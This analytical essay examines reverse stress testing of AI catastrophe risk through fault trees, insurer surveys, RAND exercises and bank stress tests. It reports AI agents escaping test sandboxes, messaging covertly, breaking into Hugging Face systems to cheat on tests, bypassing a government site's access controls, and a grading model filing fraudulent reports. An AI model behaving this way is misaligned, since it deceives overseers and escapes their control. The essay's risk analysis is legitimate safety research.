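The best evidence on misuse comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In April, an AI model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest one in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

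AISI had spent five months building and securing this network, and had left no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. According to AISI, the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold.

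The test made the attack easier in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such tasks. Those safeguards are improving. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a criminal can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be quite different.

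To cause a catastrophe, attackers who broke into a network would also have to do damage that engineers could not repair in time, and the AISI test did not measure repair.

There is more evidence on misalignment, mostly from OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking skills of several models on computers meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, passed messages to one another through unapproved channels, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly trying to cheat on their tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May. A team noticed some of the activity later that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. The alert that uncovered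 the intrusion came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

OpenAI then began stopping the tests and locked away the model that was mainly responsible. The shutdown worked, although the problem had gone undetected for weeks. The company was free to stop its own tests, and no government was relying on those agents for its defence. A similar failure during a war might have gone differently, but this incident is no evidence either way.

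By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of this kind. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that the company discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI model that graded its work did not consistently flag this. In another, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. If developers use AI models to check other AI models, a fault shared by both could prevent detection completely.

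*Documented AI Agent Incidents* adds to the evidence from OpenAI. It lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and did something to hide it. But the catalogue contains only cases that people noticed and reported, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is.

Newer models may be better aligned but harder to monitor, and these two changes could cancel out. OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the limits of its task. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. If a country has a 20% chance of using a seriously misaligned system, and a 50% chance of missing the misalignment if it does, the chance of a hidden misaligned system is 10%. If better training halves the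 chance of misalignment but the misalignment becomes impossible to detect, the chance of a hidden misaligned system is still 10%.

### An invented example

The following country and its numbers are invented. The country has four defences against an AI catastrophe.

| Defence | How it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Engineers notice that an AI system is misaligned and remove it | Misalignment (M) |
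| Agreed shutdown | The country and its rival both switch off their most powerful AI systems if either reports unexplained damage | Conflict (C) |
| Repair | The country's engineers restore power, water and hospitals after an attack | Misuse (U) |
| Outside help | Other countries send engineers and equipment | Conflict (C) |

M here means a misaligned system that evades detection, U means an AI-assisted attack that does more damage than the country's own engineers can repair, and C means a conflict serious enough to end cooperation. The agreed shutdown is a backup for detection, because it works even if nobody knows which system is at fault, and outside help is a backup for the country's own repair work.

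Catastrophe follows if detection and shutdown both fail, or if repair and outside help both fail. In fault-tree notation, that is

(M × C) + (U × C).

The smallest fatal combinations (the minimal cut sets) are misalignment with conflict, {M, C}, and misuse with conflict, {U, C}. No route is fatal alone. Misalignment and misuse together are not fatal because, without conflict, the rival would still honour the shutdown agreement and other countries would still send help.

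Suppose the chances in a given year are 0.1 for M, 0.2 for U and 0.05 for C, and that conditions arising in the same year always overlap. If they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is the chance of conflict multiplied by the chance of at least one of the others:

0.05 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.014.

Now suppose that conflict makes the other two twice as likely, because governments rush untested systems into use and hostile states help attackers. During a conflict, M has a chance of 0.2 and U a chance of 0.4, so the total rises to

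0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.026.

The country could try to make the shutdown agreement survive a conflict, perhaps by having inspectors from a neutral state carry it out. That would remove {M, C} and leave only {U, C}, which has a chance of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

| Version of the example | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Independent conditions | 1.4% |
| Conflict doubles the other two | 2.6% |
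| The same, but the shutdown agreement survives conflict | 2.0% |
| The same, but outside help survives conflict | 1.0% |
| The same, but both survive | 0% |

Perfect alignment would have the same effect as the durable shutdown agreement, because both remove {M, C} and leave {U, C}. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a fault tree, arguing that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, including misuse of aligned systems, and that solving alignment would eliminate only one of them.

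The 0% in the last row is not believable. It means only that the country would have blocked the only two routes in the tree.

### Which results depend on the numbers

Conflict is in both minimal cut sets, so preventing it prevents catastrophe in this tree whatever the numbers are. Reducing it also helps more than an equal reduction in the other routes. Let m and u be the chances of misalignment and misuse during a conflict. The chance of catastrophe is

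P(C) × (m + u − mu).

Halving P(C) halves the total. Halving both m and u changes the bracket to m/2 + u/2 − mu/4, which exceeds half its original value by mu/4. Halving the chance of conflict therefore lowers the total more than halving both misalignment and misuse, to 1.3% rather than 1.4% with the numbers above. But halving the chance of a war may be far more expensive than halving either of the others, so this result alone doesn't justify spending all the country's money on diplomacy.

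The choice between the shutdown agreement and outside help is much less secure. Outside help does more good in the table only because misuse is more likely than misalignment during a conflict. If the two probabilities were swapped, the two results would be swapped too.

Timing can also reverse the choice. Suppose a conflict lasts 13 weeks and the worst damage from an attack lasts two, and each starts at a random point in the year. They overlap only if the attack starts during the conflict or in the two weeks before it, so the chance is about 15 in 52, or 29%. With the original independent figures, the chance of {U, C} falls from 1% to about 0.3%. A hidden misaligned system might stay in service all year, in which case {M, C} remains at 0.5%. The shutdown agreement is then the better investment, even though the yearly chances of M, U and C have not changed.

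The tradeoff between alignment and misuse also affects the total. If better alignment halved m from 0.2 to 0.1 but raised u from 0.4 to 0.5, the total would rise from 2.6% to 2.75%. It would stay at 2.6% if u rose only to about 0.47. An analyst who ignored the tradeoff would recommend a measure that made the country slightly less safe.

### Which results depend on the tree

Changing the structure of the tree can affect the results more than changing the numbers in it. Suppose the attackers can also destroy the equipment that both countries need to carry out the shutdown. Misuse then prevents shutdown as well as repair, which adds a third minimal cut set, {M, U}, a combination that can cause a catastrophe in peacetime.

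| What the country does | Original tree | Misuse also defeats shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Halves the chance of conflict | 1.3% | 3.25% |
| Halves the chance of misalignment | 2.3% | 3.25% |
| Halves the chance of misuse | 1.8% | 2.75% |

Adding one arrow changes the best policy from reducing conflict to reducing misuse. Even a world without conflict would now have a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. Finding that arrow takes someone who knows how the shutdown equipment works and asks what else could break it, and more precise estimates of the three probabilities would not have revealed it.

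The original tree also assumes that a government would remove an AI system once it knew the system was misaligned, but a government at war might keep it running. Detection would then give no protection during a conflict, and m would have to be the chance that the country uses any seriously misaligned system, detected or not. That chance is at least as high as the chance that it uses an undetected one.

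Finally, one of the routes may be fatal on its own. If conflict alone could reach the breaking point, for instance through nuclear war, then {C} would be a minimal cut set and both pairs would disappear from the list. The chance of catastrophe would be the full 5%. Preventing conflict would still be the best policy, but neither the shutdown agreement nor outside help would change the total. The pairs are worth studying only if there is good reason to think that people could survive each route separately. The researchers who worry most about misalignment would probably reject that premise for M.

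### Causes that nobody listed

This kind of search can miss the real cause. Barrett and colleagues concede that, as far as they know, no method of hazard analysis can guarantee finding every path to loss of control. One missing cause can make a big difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that would leave the country's engineers too sick to work and other countries unable to help. Even without an attack, ordinary breakdowns would pile up with nobody to repair them. Including this pandemic would raise the total from 2.6% to about 3.6%, but an analyst thinking only about AI might never include it.

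Starting the list with defences instead of threats helps. A country can't foresee every reason why repair might fail, but it can ask how long its power grid would last without repairs and whether outside help depends on the same roads, phones or people. A drill in which half the engineers stay at home tests how well the grid copes with a staff shortage, whether the cause is a pandemic, a war, a strike or something nobody has thought of.

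*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make the list longer. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. People tend to judge future risks only from the first group. In the proposal, one team writes detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The teams then repeat the exercise to move more events from the third group into the second.

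American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. In a mathematical model by Carpenter and colleagues, their process also gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, under certain assumptions about costs. The model is a reason to try the process on AI, but it can't show how many of the important scenarios a real team would think of.

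Keeping the two teams apart helps to guard against the conjunction fallacy. Two separate teams of scenario writers would be useful for another reason. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. An analyst can treat lists of causes in the same way. If one team finds a causes, the other finds b, and c appear on both lists, the estimated total is

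a × b ÷ c.

Suppose the teams find 20 and 15 causes, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 30, and together they have found 25, so perhaps five are missing. The estimate assumes the teams think independently and all causes are equally easy to find. If both teams have read the same books, they will share too many causes and the estimate will be too low, so it is probably best to treat the estimate as a minimum. A small overlap is the more reliable result, because it means the list is far from complete.

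### Opponents who look for the gap

Attackers might study a country's defences and exploit whatever its stress tests left out, whereas interest rates don't move in response to a bank's stress test. If officials publish their minimal cut sets, they tell attackers which two things to break, and attackers can look for a new weakness once officials fix an old one.

AI systems can do this without a human attacker. After finding a problem in early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service and closed the routes it knew about. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents had found another way to reach the internet by 8 July, the day the team finished rebuilding. They found it by persistently trying to finish their tasks, not by fighting the security team.

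Ordinary probabilities are therefore misleading for any condition that an opponent can choose. In the invented country, u was 0.4 during a conflict. But an attacker who understood the tree would wait for a conflict before striking. If such an attacker exists and has the means, u is close to 1, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 5%, which is the chance of conflict.

| Defence that survives conflict | Misuse at 40% during a conflict | Attackers always strike during a conflict |
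|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.6% | 5% |
| Shutdown agreement | 2.0% | 5% |
| Outside help | 1.0% | 1% |

The durable shutdown agreement achieves nothing against these attackers, because they always use the other cut set, but securing outside help still works. The country should therefore compare its options by how much risk would remain after an opponent has seen the choice and responded. An opponent who can also provoke a conflict is more dangerous still. If attackers could double the chance of conflict to 10% by making their attack look like a rival state's work, the chance of catastrophe with neither durable defence in place would also double.

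However, attackers cannot use a cut set that includes a condition they cannot cause and that never arises otherwise. Attackers who wait for a war also give the country time to find them, and a misaligned AI system that waits may be replaced by a newer model first. The country can make attacks harder to plan by holding drills without warning and keeping the details of its weaknesses secret. It should also have people attack each new defence before relying on it, and then search the tree again, since every fix changes which combination is easiest to exploit.

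## AI exercises that come closest

A search for "reverse stress test" in a large archive of research papers finds papers about finance and none about AI catastrophe. The search misses most company and government reports, so someone may have published such a test for AI elsewhere or run one privately. The gap is not very surprising. Hurlin and colleagues point out that even within finance, researchers have developed the mathematical version of reverse stress testing mainly for portfolios of traded investments and largely neglected ordinary bank lending.

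Insurers, policy researchers and AI companies run exercises that use parts of the method under other names. The exercises differ in whether they start from the disaster and work back, whether they combine misalignment, misuse and conflict, and whether they search for scenarios or examine one chosen in advance.

### Insurers and the attack that never happened

In the most detailed proposal, an essay published in August, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) urge the US government to copy a yearly survey in which insurers estimate what an imaginary terrorist attack would cost them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers had too few past cases to price the risk of another, and in 2002 Congress passed a law under which the government shares the largest losses. The Treasury began the survey, known as a data call, in 2016. Each year's call has a new scenario (Federal Register,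 2026).

Officials write and publish the scenario. Each insurer goes through its policies, works out the total loss, and divides it among its policyholders, itself, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government. A contractor collects the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals.

The scenario in the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) takes place in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. Terrorists seize a cargo jet full of fuel and blow it up 70 metres above the ground. The explosion damages everything within 500 metres, including eleven data centres and an electricity substation. At the same time, the group uses malware it planted earlier to attack a large cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and storage. Together, the attacks shut down all of the provider's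 American services. A quarter of the services return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours, a third after three days and the rest after a week, so the average outage lasts about three days.

This is a genuine combined scenario. The explosion disrupts a hub for the world's internet traffic, and the malware slows the recovery. But insurers estimate the losses only for both attacks together, so nobody can tell from their answers how much of the damage comes from the combination. To find out, the Treasury would have to ask about the plane and the malware separately as well, and calculate

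L(plane and malware) − L(plane) − L(malware).

The officials fix almost every detail, down to the coordinates of the explosion, but each insurer chooses the cloud provider whose failure would cost it the most. This is a very small search for the worst case. It suits an insurer that wants to know its own weakness, but it makes the totals harder to interpret, as two invented insurers show:

| Provider that fails | Loss to insurer 1 | Loss to insurer 2 | Total |
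|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | $300m | $100m | $400m |
| Provider B | $100m | $250m | $350m |
| Each insurer's own worst case | $300m | $250m | $550m |

No attack on a single provider could cost these insurers $550 million. To find the worst total, a government would have to ask every insurer for its losses from an attack on each large provider, add them up by provider, and then pick the highest.

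The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) projects losses of about $1.6 billion on property and injured workers, not counting losses on cyber policies. The government would pay about $0.4 billion of the $1.6 billion. The survey has covered far larger disasters. Carpenter and his co-authors mention a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that cost more than $240 billion.

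Participation is high because the law requires it. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the essay cites an estimate of more than 700 companies in 2017, compared with 57 firms in the disaster exercises that the London insurance market Lloyd's ran in 2023. However, fewer companies answer the question about the scenario, because the Treasury excuses small insurers from it. The programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. Insurers also have to spend time on it, and the form for larger companies takes about 90 hours to complete. Even if 700 companies all filled in that form, the total would be 63,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 30 people, which is modest for a national exercise.

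### Would it work for AI?

Carpenter and colleagues expect critics to say that AI catastrophes are too unpredictable and too large for such a survey, and that one could trigger another. They answer that the damage would often be familiar whatever its cause, that terrorism also seemed impossible to insure in late 2001, and that any policy on AI will have to grow along with the technology.

The first answer is the best. An insurer that can estimate the cost of a week without cloud computing doesn't need to know whether terrorists or an AI system caused it. But this works only for losses that lead to insurance claims. Nobody can claim for an AI system that has escaped human control but caused no damage yet, and once it does cause damage, it may be too late to prevent the catastrophe. The survey also counts deaths mainly through insurance for injured workers. In the Ashburn scenario, 40% of the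 insured workers inside the blast zone die, but the total would exclude a passer-by who died without a relevant policy.

The programme also has a ceiling, which in 2025 was $100 billion of losses a year for insurers and the government combined. The Treasury cites estimates of up to $625 billion in losses from the worst attacks with nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Insurers may have little commercial reason to study losses that far above the ceiling, and those losses matter most for AI catastrophe.

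Combining an AI failure with a conflict would cause a different problem, because in a crisis between two states it might be that nobody knew who was responsible. Insurers need to know this before they can say which policies pay. In the Ashburn scenario, they are told that a terrorist group with no ties to a state has claimed responsibility and that the government has quickly accepted the claim.

The August essay proposes only the forward version of the survey, but the government could easily reverse it by asking each insurer which AI-related event would bankrupt it and then looking for events that appear in many answers. The UK's old rule on reverse stress tests applied to insurers as well as banks, so the request would not be completely new to the industry.

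### The model behind the proposal

Carpenter worked out the theory with another group of co-authors in *Dark Speculation*, the 2025 paper that keeps scenario writers apart from the underwriters who price their scenarios. The model treats each type of catastrophe as something that strikes at random, λ times a year on average, and causes an average loss of ξ. The expected loss per year is

λ × ξ.

A catastrophe that happens once a century and costs $100 billion has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Now suppose an analyst relies on past events and has only a chance π of taking this one into account, because it has never happened. Compared with a team that has written and priced the scenario, the analyst is wrong on average by

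(π − 1) × λ × ξ.

If π is one in four, the analyst's estimate is $0.75 billion too low. The paper's main result is that these shortfalls add up across every catastrophe that somebody could have imagined, and that the analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model measures the analyst's error against the team's estimate, which presupposes that the team's estimate is better. Carpenter and colleagues allow the underwriters to make mistakes about the size of losses, but in the basic version these average out to zero. Suppose the underwriters believe the catastrophe happens once every 40 years, which gives an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year when the true figure is $1 billion. The careless analyst, who counts only a quarter of the underwriters' figure, gets about $0.6 billion, which is closer to the truth.

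The paper considers underwriters who are too anxious, and suggests that keeping them apart from the writers will make them more sceptical of wild stories. That is plausible for terrorism, where underwriters can lose money if they misjudge the risk, but less certain for AI catastrophe, where they have had no claims to learn from.

The model also gives a rule for when to stop, which is when what people expect to learn from another round, including new ways to limit the damage, is no longer worth more than the cost of writing and pricing the scenario. If other analysts gradually learn to imagine disasters without help, the early rounds are worth the most, which favours trying a few before setting up a permanent institute. But if AI keeps creating new kinds of risk, the exercise may never run out of useful scenarios.

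For combinations, the model has a serious limitation, because it adds up separate types of catastrophe. Suppose misalignment has a 10% chance of causing trouble in a given year and does $2 billion of damage on its own, while conflict has a 5% chance and does $50 billion. Together they do $400 billion. Underwriters who price the two separately will expect a yearly loss of

0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 50 = $2.7 billion.

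If the two are independent, the correct figure includes the years in which both happen:

0.095 × 2 + 0.045 × 50 + 0.005 × 400 = $4.4 billion.

The underwriters could correct their estimate if somebody gave them a scenario that included both risks. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real risks can be correlated and trigger one another, and argue that a modified model could allow for this. But the process depends on the scenario writers thinking of the right combination.

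One requirement does bring the process closer to a reverse stress test. To help people limit the damage, a scenario must include at least one event that somebody could have changed to prevent the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The authorities might have stopped the attack when the terrorist questioned the model, or later by monitoring laboratories. Looking for such an event is much like an engineer's search for the cheapest way to break a minimal cut set.

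### A rogue AI that looks like a foreign attack

The clearest published example of an exercise that mixes misalignment with conflict comes from RAND, whose study of human extinction also worked backwards from a disaster. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. A total of fifty people, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers.

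In the first half, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, a week later, the players learn that AI agents are acting on their own and spreading through computer systems around the world. The agents' motives are unknown.

The players wanted completely different responses depending on whom they blamed:

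| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, ideally with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation. A misaligned AI system could start a war without intending to, because a government might blame its rival and act before learning the truth.

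An invented calculation shows how sure a government would need to be. Suppose that preparing for war when a rogue AI is responsible would do $900 billion of avoidable damage, and that cooperating with China when China is responsible would do $300 billion. If p is the probability that China is responsible, preparing for war is the better choice only if

p × 300 > (1 − p) × 900,

or p is above 75%. Few governments could be that confident within days of a cyberattack. The players accordingly asked for faster ways to trace AI-assisted attacks. They also looked for steps that would help whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

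The players' discussion of shutdown is at least as relevant to loss of control. In every run, they doubted whether the country could switch off its vulnerable machines on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to disconnect them, and they expected emergency measures to seriously harm the economy.

Players are not a random sample of future leaders, and people behave differently when no lives are at stake, so the exercise can't show how likely such a war is. It is better evidence about missing preparations. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps in another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, without relying on players' reactions. Developers' safety frameworks had no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies also disagreed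 about which warning signs to look for. The study recommends that developers agree in advance when to raise the alarm and regularly practise raising it. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices, which is a good reason to look for combinations that delay detection.

RAND has also combined misuse with conflict. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In their scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, and they also debated at what point such weapons should lead to military escalation. The combination is dangerous because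 governments may mistake an accident for an attack, much as the players in the other exercise could mistake a rogue AI for China.

### Stress tests for AI in finance

Bank supervisors already have most of the tools to test what AI could do to the financial system. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI stress tests of this kind. Carpenter and his co-authors recount in an essay that in April, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met leading banks to discuss the dangers of Claude Mythos, a new AI model from Anthropic.

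A financial test would have a clear advantage over most other AI exercises, because banks can express the result as a fall in their capital ratios. It could also start from a given fall and work back to possible causes. The ECB's 2026 exercise came fairly close to testing AI risk this way, since most of the banks named cyberattacks as a possible disruption. If supervisors counted the losses from those attacks and asked how AI could make the attacks faster or more frequent, they would have a reverse stress test of one important AI risk.

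It would still be a test of banks. An AI-assisted attack that disabled hospitals might barely affect bank capital, while a collapse in the share prices of AI companies could hurt banks badly even if no AI system did anything dangerous. A financial test would contribute most to the study of AI catastrophe if it covered the connections between financial failures and other kinds of damage, such as a payment system that stops working when a government needs to pay for emergency repairs.

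### What developers and the EU code assess

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these frameworks. One of them works backwards from "a set of catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" and maps what could cause each outcome. The evaluation gave that framework's risk modelling method only 39%.

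This framework's thresholds depend on how far an AI model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. Asking what difference the model makes is sensible, but the test could miss shared responsibility. Suppose an attacker needs help from an AI model, and either of two companies' models could provide it. Taken literally, neither model is unique, so neither company would have to act, even though the attack would fail if both acted. A threshold that treats the rest of the world as fixed would also miss that the same model may make little difference in peacetime but a decisive one when a war has taken engineers away from their normal work.

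The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the makers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks (large-scale risks to society), as well as measure what their models can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Measure 3.3 of the code requires "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and that experts have not agreed on what they are. A company could probably model each risk separately and still argue that it had met this requirement.

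Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, even within a single risk. One reason is that accounting for correlations takes a lot of work. A risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. But assuming independence can make attacks look much harder than they are. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI model succeeds at each step half the time on average. If the steps are independent, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. Now suppose half of all AI models are good at hacking and succeed at 80% of steps, while the other half succeed at 20%. The average for each step is still 50%, but the attack works about 16% of the time.

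Existing models also cover only some of the possible scenarios, so the workshop's participants thought that many estimates were best read as lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government decide which danger to tackle first, but it can't show that an AI model is safe. Nobody can check the estimates against a record of past AI catastrophes either, so the researchers suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the models produce different estimates of the total damage but the same safeguard helps most in all of them, that result is useful, much as a bank can rank its routes to failure without knowing their probabilities.

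The closest of these methods adapts the nuclear industry's risk assessments to AI. Analysts work forward from an AI system's features, such as its abilities and the tools it can use, to the harm it could do. They also work backward from the parts of society that could be harmed to the features that would make the harm possible. Going through a structured list of features and examining how they interact is more systematic than picking a few famous scenarios. Because the method starts from the features of AI systems, however, analysts would have to add outside conditions, such as a broken hotline between two governments.

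### Searching for the assumption that fails

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise that is closer still to a reverse stress test, though only for misalignment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at every intellectual task.) In this "alignment stress test", researchers take the argument that an AI system is safe and identify a property the argument depends on. A team of testers then looks for any situation in which that property fails, choosing whatever conditions the argument leaves open.

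Suppose the argument depends on staff switching off the system within an hour of an alarm. Testers who thought only about misalignment would look for ways the system could hide its behaviour or block the order. Testers could also imagine a war in which half the engineers are away and a general insists that the system stay on. The argument has to hold in every situation the company intends it to cover, so one realistic counterexample is enough to show a weakness, while failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the argument holds.

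The table compares the exercises on the three features that matter most here.

| Exercise | Starts from the disaster? | Combines routes? | Searches for scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism data call | No | Two attacks by the same group | Only for the costliest cloud provider |
| Dark speculation | Not necessarily | If a writer thinks of it | Writers keep adding scenarios |
| RAND's rogue AI exercise | In some runs, after the crisis | Misalignment and possible war | No |
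| RAND's virus exercise | No | Misuse and an arms race | No |
| Two-way risk assessment | In part | Mainly features of AI systems | Yes, from a structured list |
| Alignment stress test | Yes, from a failed safeguard | Not by design | Yes |

RAND's rogue AI exercise would be fairly easy to extend. In some runs of the series, players look back from the crisis and ask what could have prevented it. Organisers could instead fix the outcome at the start, such as a war that begins because a government blames its rival for an AI system's attack, and vary the conditions that might lead to it. These could be whether the hotline works, whether investigators trace the attack within a day, and whether there is already a military standoff. With three yes-or-no conditions like these, four runs can cover every pair of settings, and RAND has already run its exercise four times, using the same scenario with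 different people.

Changing the scenario would have tested more conditions, but nobody could then have told whether a different result came from the conditions or the players. Separating the two would require running each version with several groups. That is feasible, since RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has already run hundreds of AI simulations.

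## Who would run the search and act on what it finds

RAND can run exercises, but it cannot make an AI company open its records or a government repair its hotline. Bank supervisors can impose similar requirements on banks, which is a large part of why their tests lead to action.

### Why banks act on the results

Judge's case study for Microsoft, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describes the usual American stress test. The regulator writes the scenario, the bank supplies the data, and the regulator calculates the result with its own model. If the bank would end up with too little capital, the regulator usually makes it keep money it would otherwise pay to shareholders.

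| Test | Who writes the scenario | Who supplies the data | Whose model calculates the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual American bank test | Supervisor | Bank | Supervisor's |
| ECB's 2026 reverse test | Bank | Bank | Bank's |
| AI developer testing itself | Developer | Developer | Developer's |

The ECB left more to the banks, but it set the loss they had to reach, and its staff could compare 110 sets of answers and question unusual answers. A developer that tests itself faces no such challenge unless someone outside the company can see the work and has the standing to object.

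Feldberg (2024), who covered several banks as a Federal Reserve analyst during the 2009 stress test, told Congress that the test was "a revelation and a revolution" in bank supervision. Supervisors had mostly examined a bank's accounts and risk management at a single point in time, and the test made them look ahead.

The 2009 test was also unusually frank, which Judge attributes to the $700 billion Congress had already given the Treasury. The Treasury could use this money to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise enough from investors. Without it, announcing that a bank was short of capital could have started a run on that bank. Judge observes that regulators hesitate to reveal bad news unless they have the tools to contain the damage. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), a speech reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet, adds that the government was also guaranteeing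 banks' funding, and that the prospect of spending public money made a rigorous and open test more important. When the results came out, the weaker banks still needed $75 billion, little more than a tenth of what Congress had authorised, though the Treasury had already spent part of the $700 billion.

### What could play the part of the $700 billion

Suppose a group of hospitals relies on an AI system, and a search finds that a fault in it would be disastrous during a cyberattack. There is a 20% chance that the two will coincide, which would cause $50 billion of damage. Replacing the system would cost $5 billion and avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, so it is worth doing. But if only $5 billion of the damage would fall on the hospitals, they would be spending $5 billion to save an expected $1 billion. They would probably keep the system, and they would have good reason not to look for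 such faults in the first place.

A public fund that paid $4 billion of the cost would remove that reason. It might also make developers and their customers careless, since somebody else would pay for their mistakes. The Treasury took shares in the banks it rescued, and an AI fund could ask for shares or repayment.

However, money would help less with AI than it did with the banks. A government can supply a bank with capital within days, but a hospital that has to switch off its AI system needs staff who remember how to work without it, and training them would take longer. The AI counterpart of the $700 billion would therefore have to include trained people, spare equipment and the legal authority to order a system withdrawn.

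### Did the banks cheat?

On a podcast with Aaron, the researcher Nathan Barnard discussed his study of what bank stress tests could teach AI regulators. He thinks AI regulators could usefully resemble central banks, with expert staff and enough independence from politicians to act quickly in a crisis. Governments could gain leverage over the leading AI companies through the computing power they need, because using a huge amount of it is hard to hide. Barnard did not want to overstate the comparison with banking and accepted that such a regulator might not cope if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly.

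Europe's experience somewhat supports the case for independence. An EU agency ran several early stress tests that missed weaknesses in banks that failed soon afterwards, and the ECB did much better in 2014. But the ECB also reviewed the quality of the banks' assets that year, so better data may explain the improvement equally well.

Barnard found no competition between countries to attract banks with easier stress tests, although banks do move business to places with looser rules. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, but other central banks copied the American test partly because it had visibly calmed the markets in 2009, and AI regulators have no such success to copy. Barnard also thinks financial laws passed after a crisis have been much better than those passed before one. If the same is true of AI, good rules may come only after the first disaster.

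He also concluded that banks have not substantially gamed the tests, which is harder to accept as it stands. Economists who compared American banks up to 2013 found that banks facing a test paid their shareholders less than untested banks did in the quarter before it, and more in other quarters. This makes a bank look a little stronger when supervisors measure it than it does for the rest of the year. Other researchers found that supervisors treated large banks no more leniently than small ones, which is evidence against favouritism but doesn't show what the banks did to prepare. The tests were certainly more than a formality, since Citigroup's market value dropped by 6% when it failed one in 2014.

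In those years the Federal Reserve kept its models secret. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, had to keep them fully informed of changes to its model. The regulator left the model unchanged for years and still used data from the early 1990s. House prices fell 13% in its harshest scenario and 18% in the actual crisis. Both companies passed the test easily, then needed $191 billion of public money to stay solvent. The mild scenario and old data explain much of the test's failure, whether or not the companies exploited their knowledge of the model. The Federal Reserve has now published its own models, so the reassuring evidence from its years of secrecy may no longer apply.

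Banks can skew their internal tests even more easily, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did when they changed assumptions in its liquidity tests. Barnard's conclusion is fair for the early official American tests, if it means that banks did not escape them, but it is too generous to stress testing in general.

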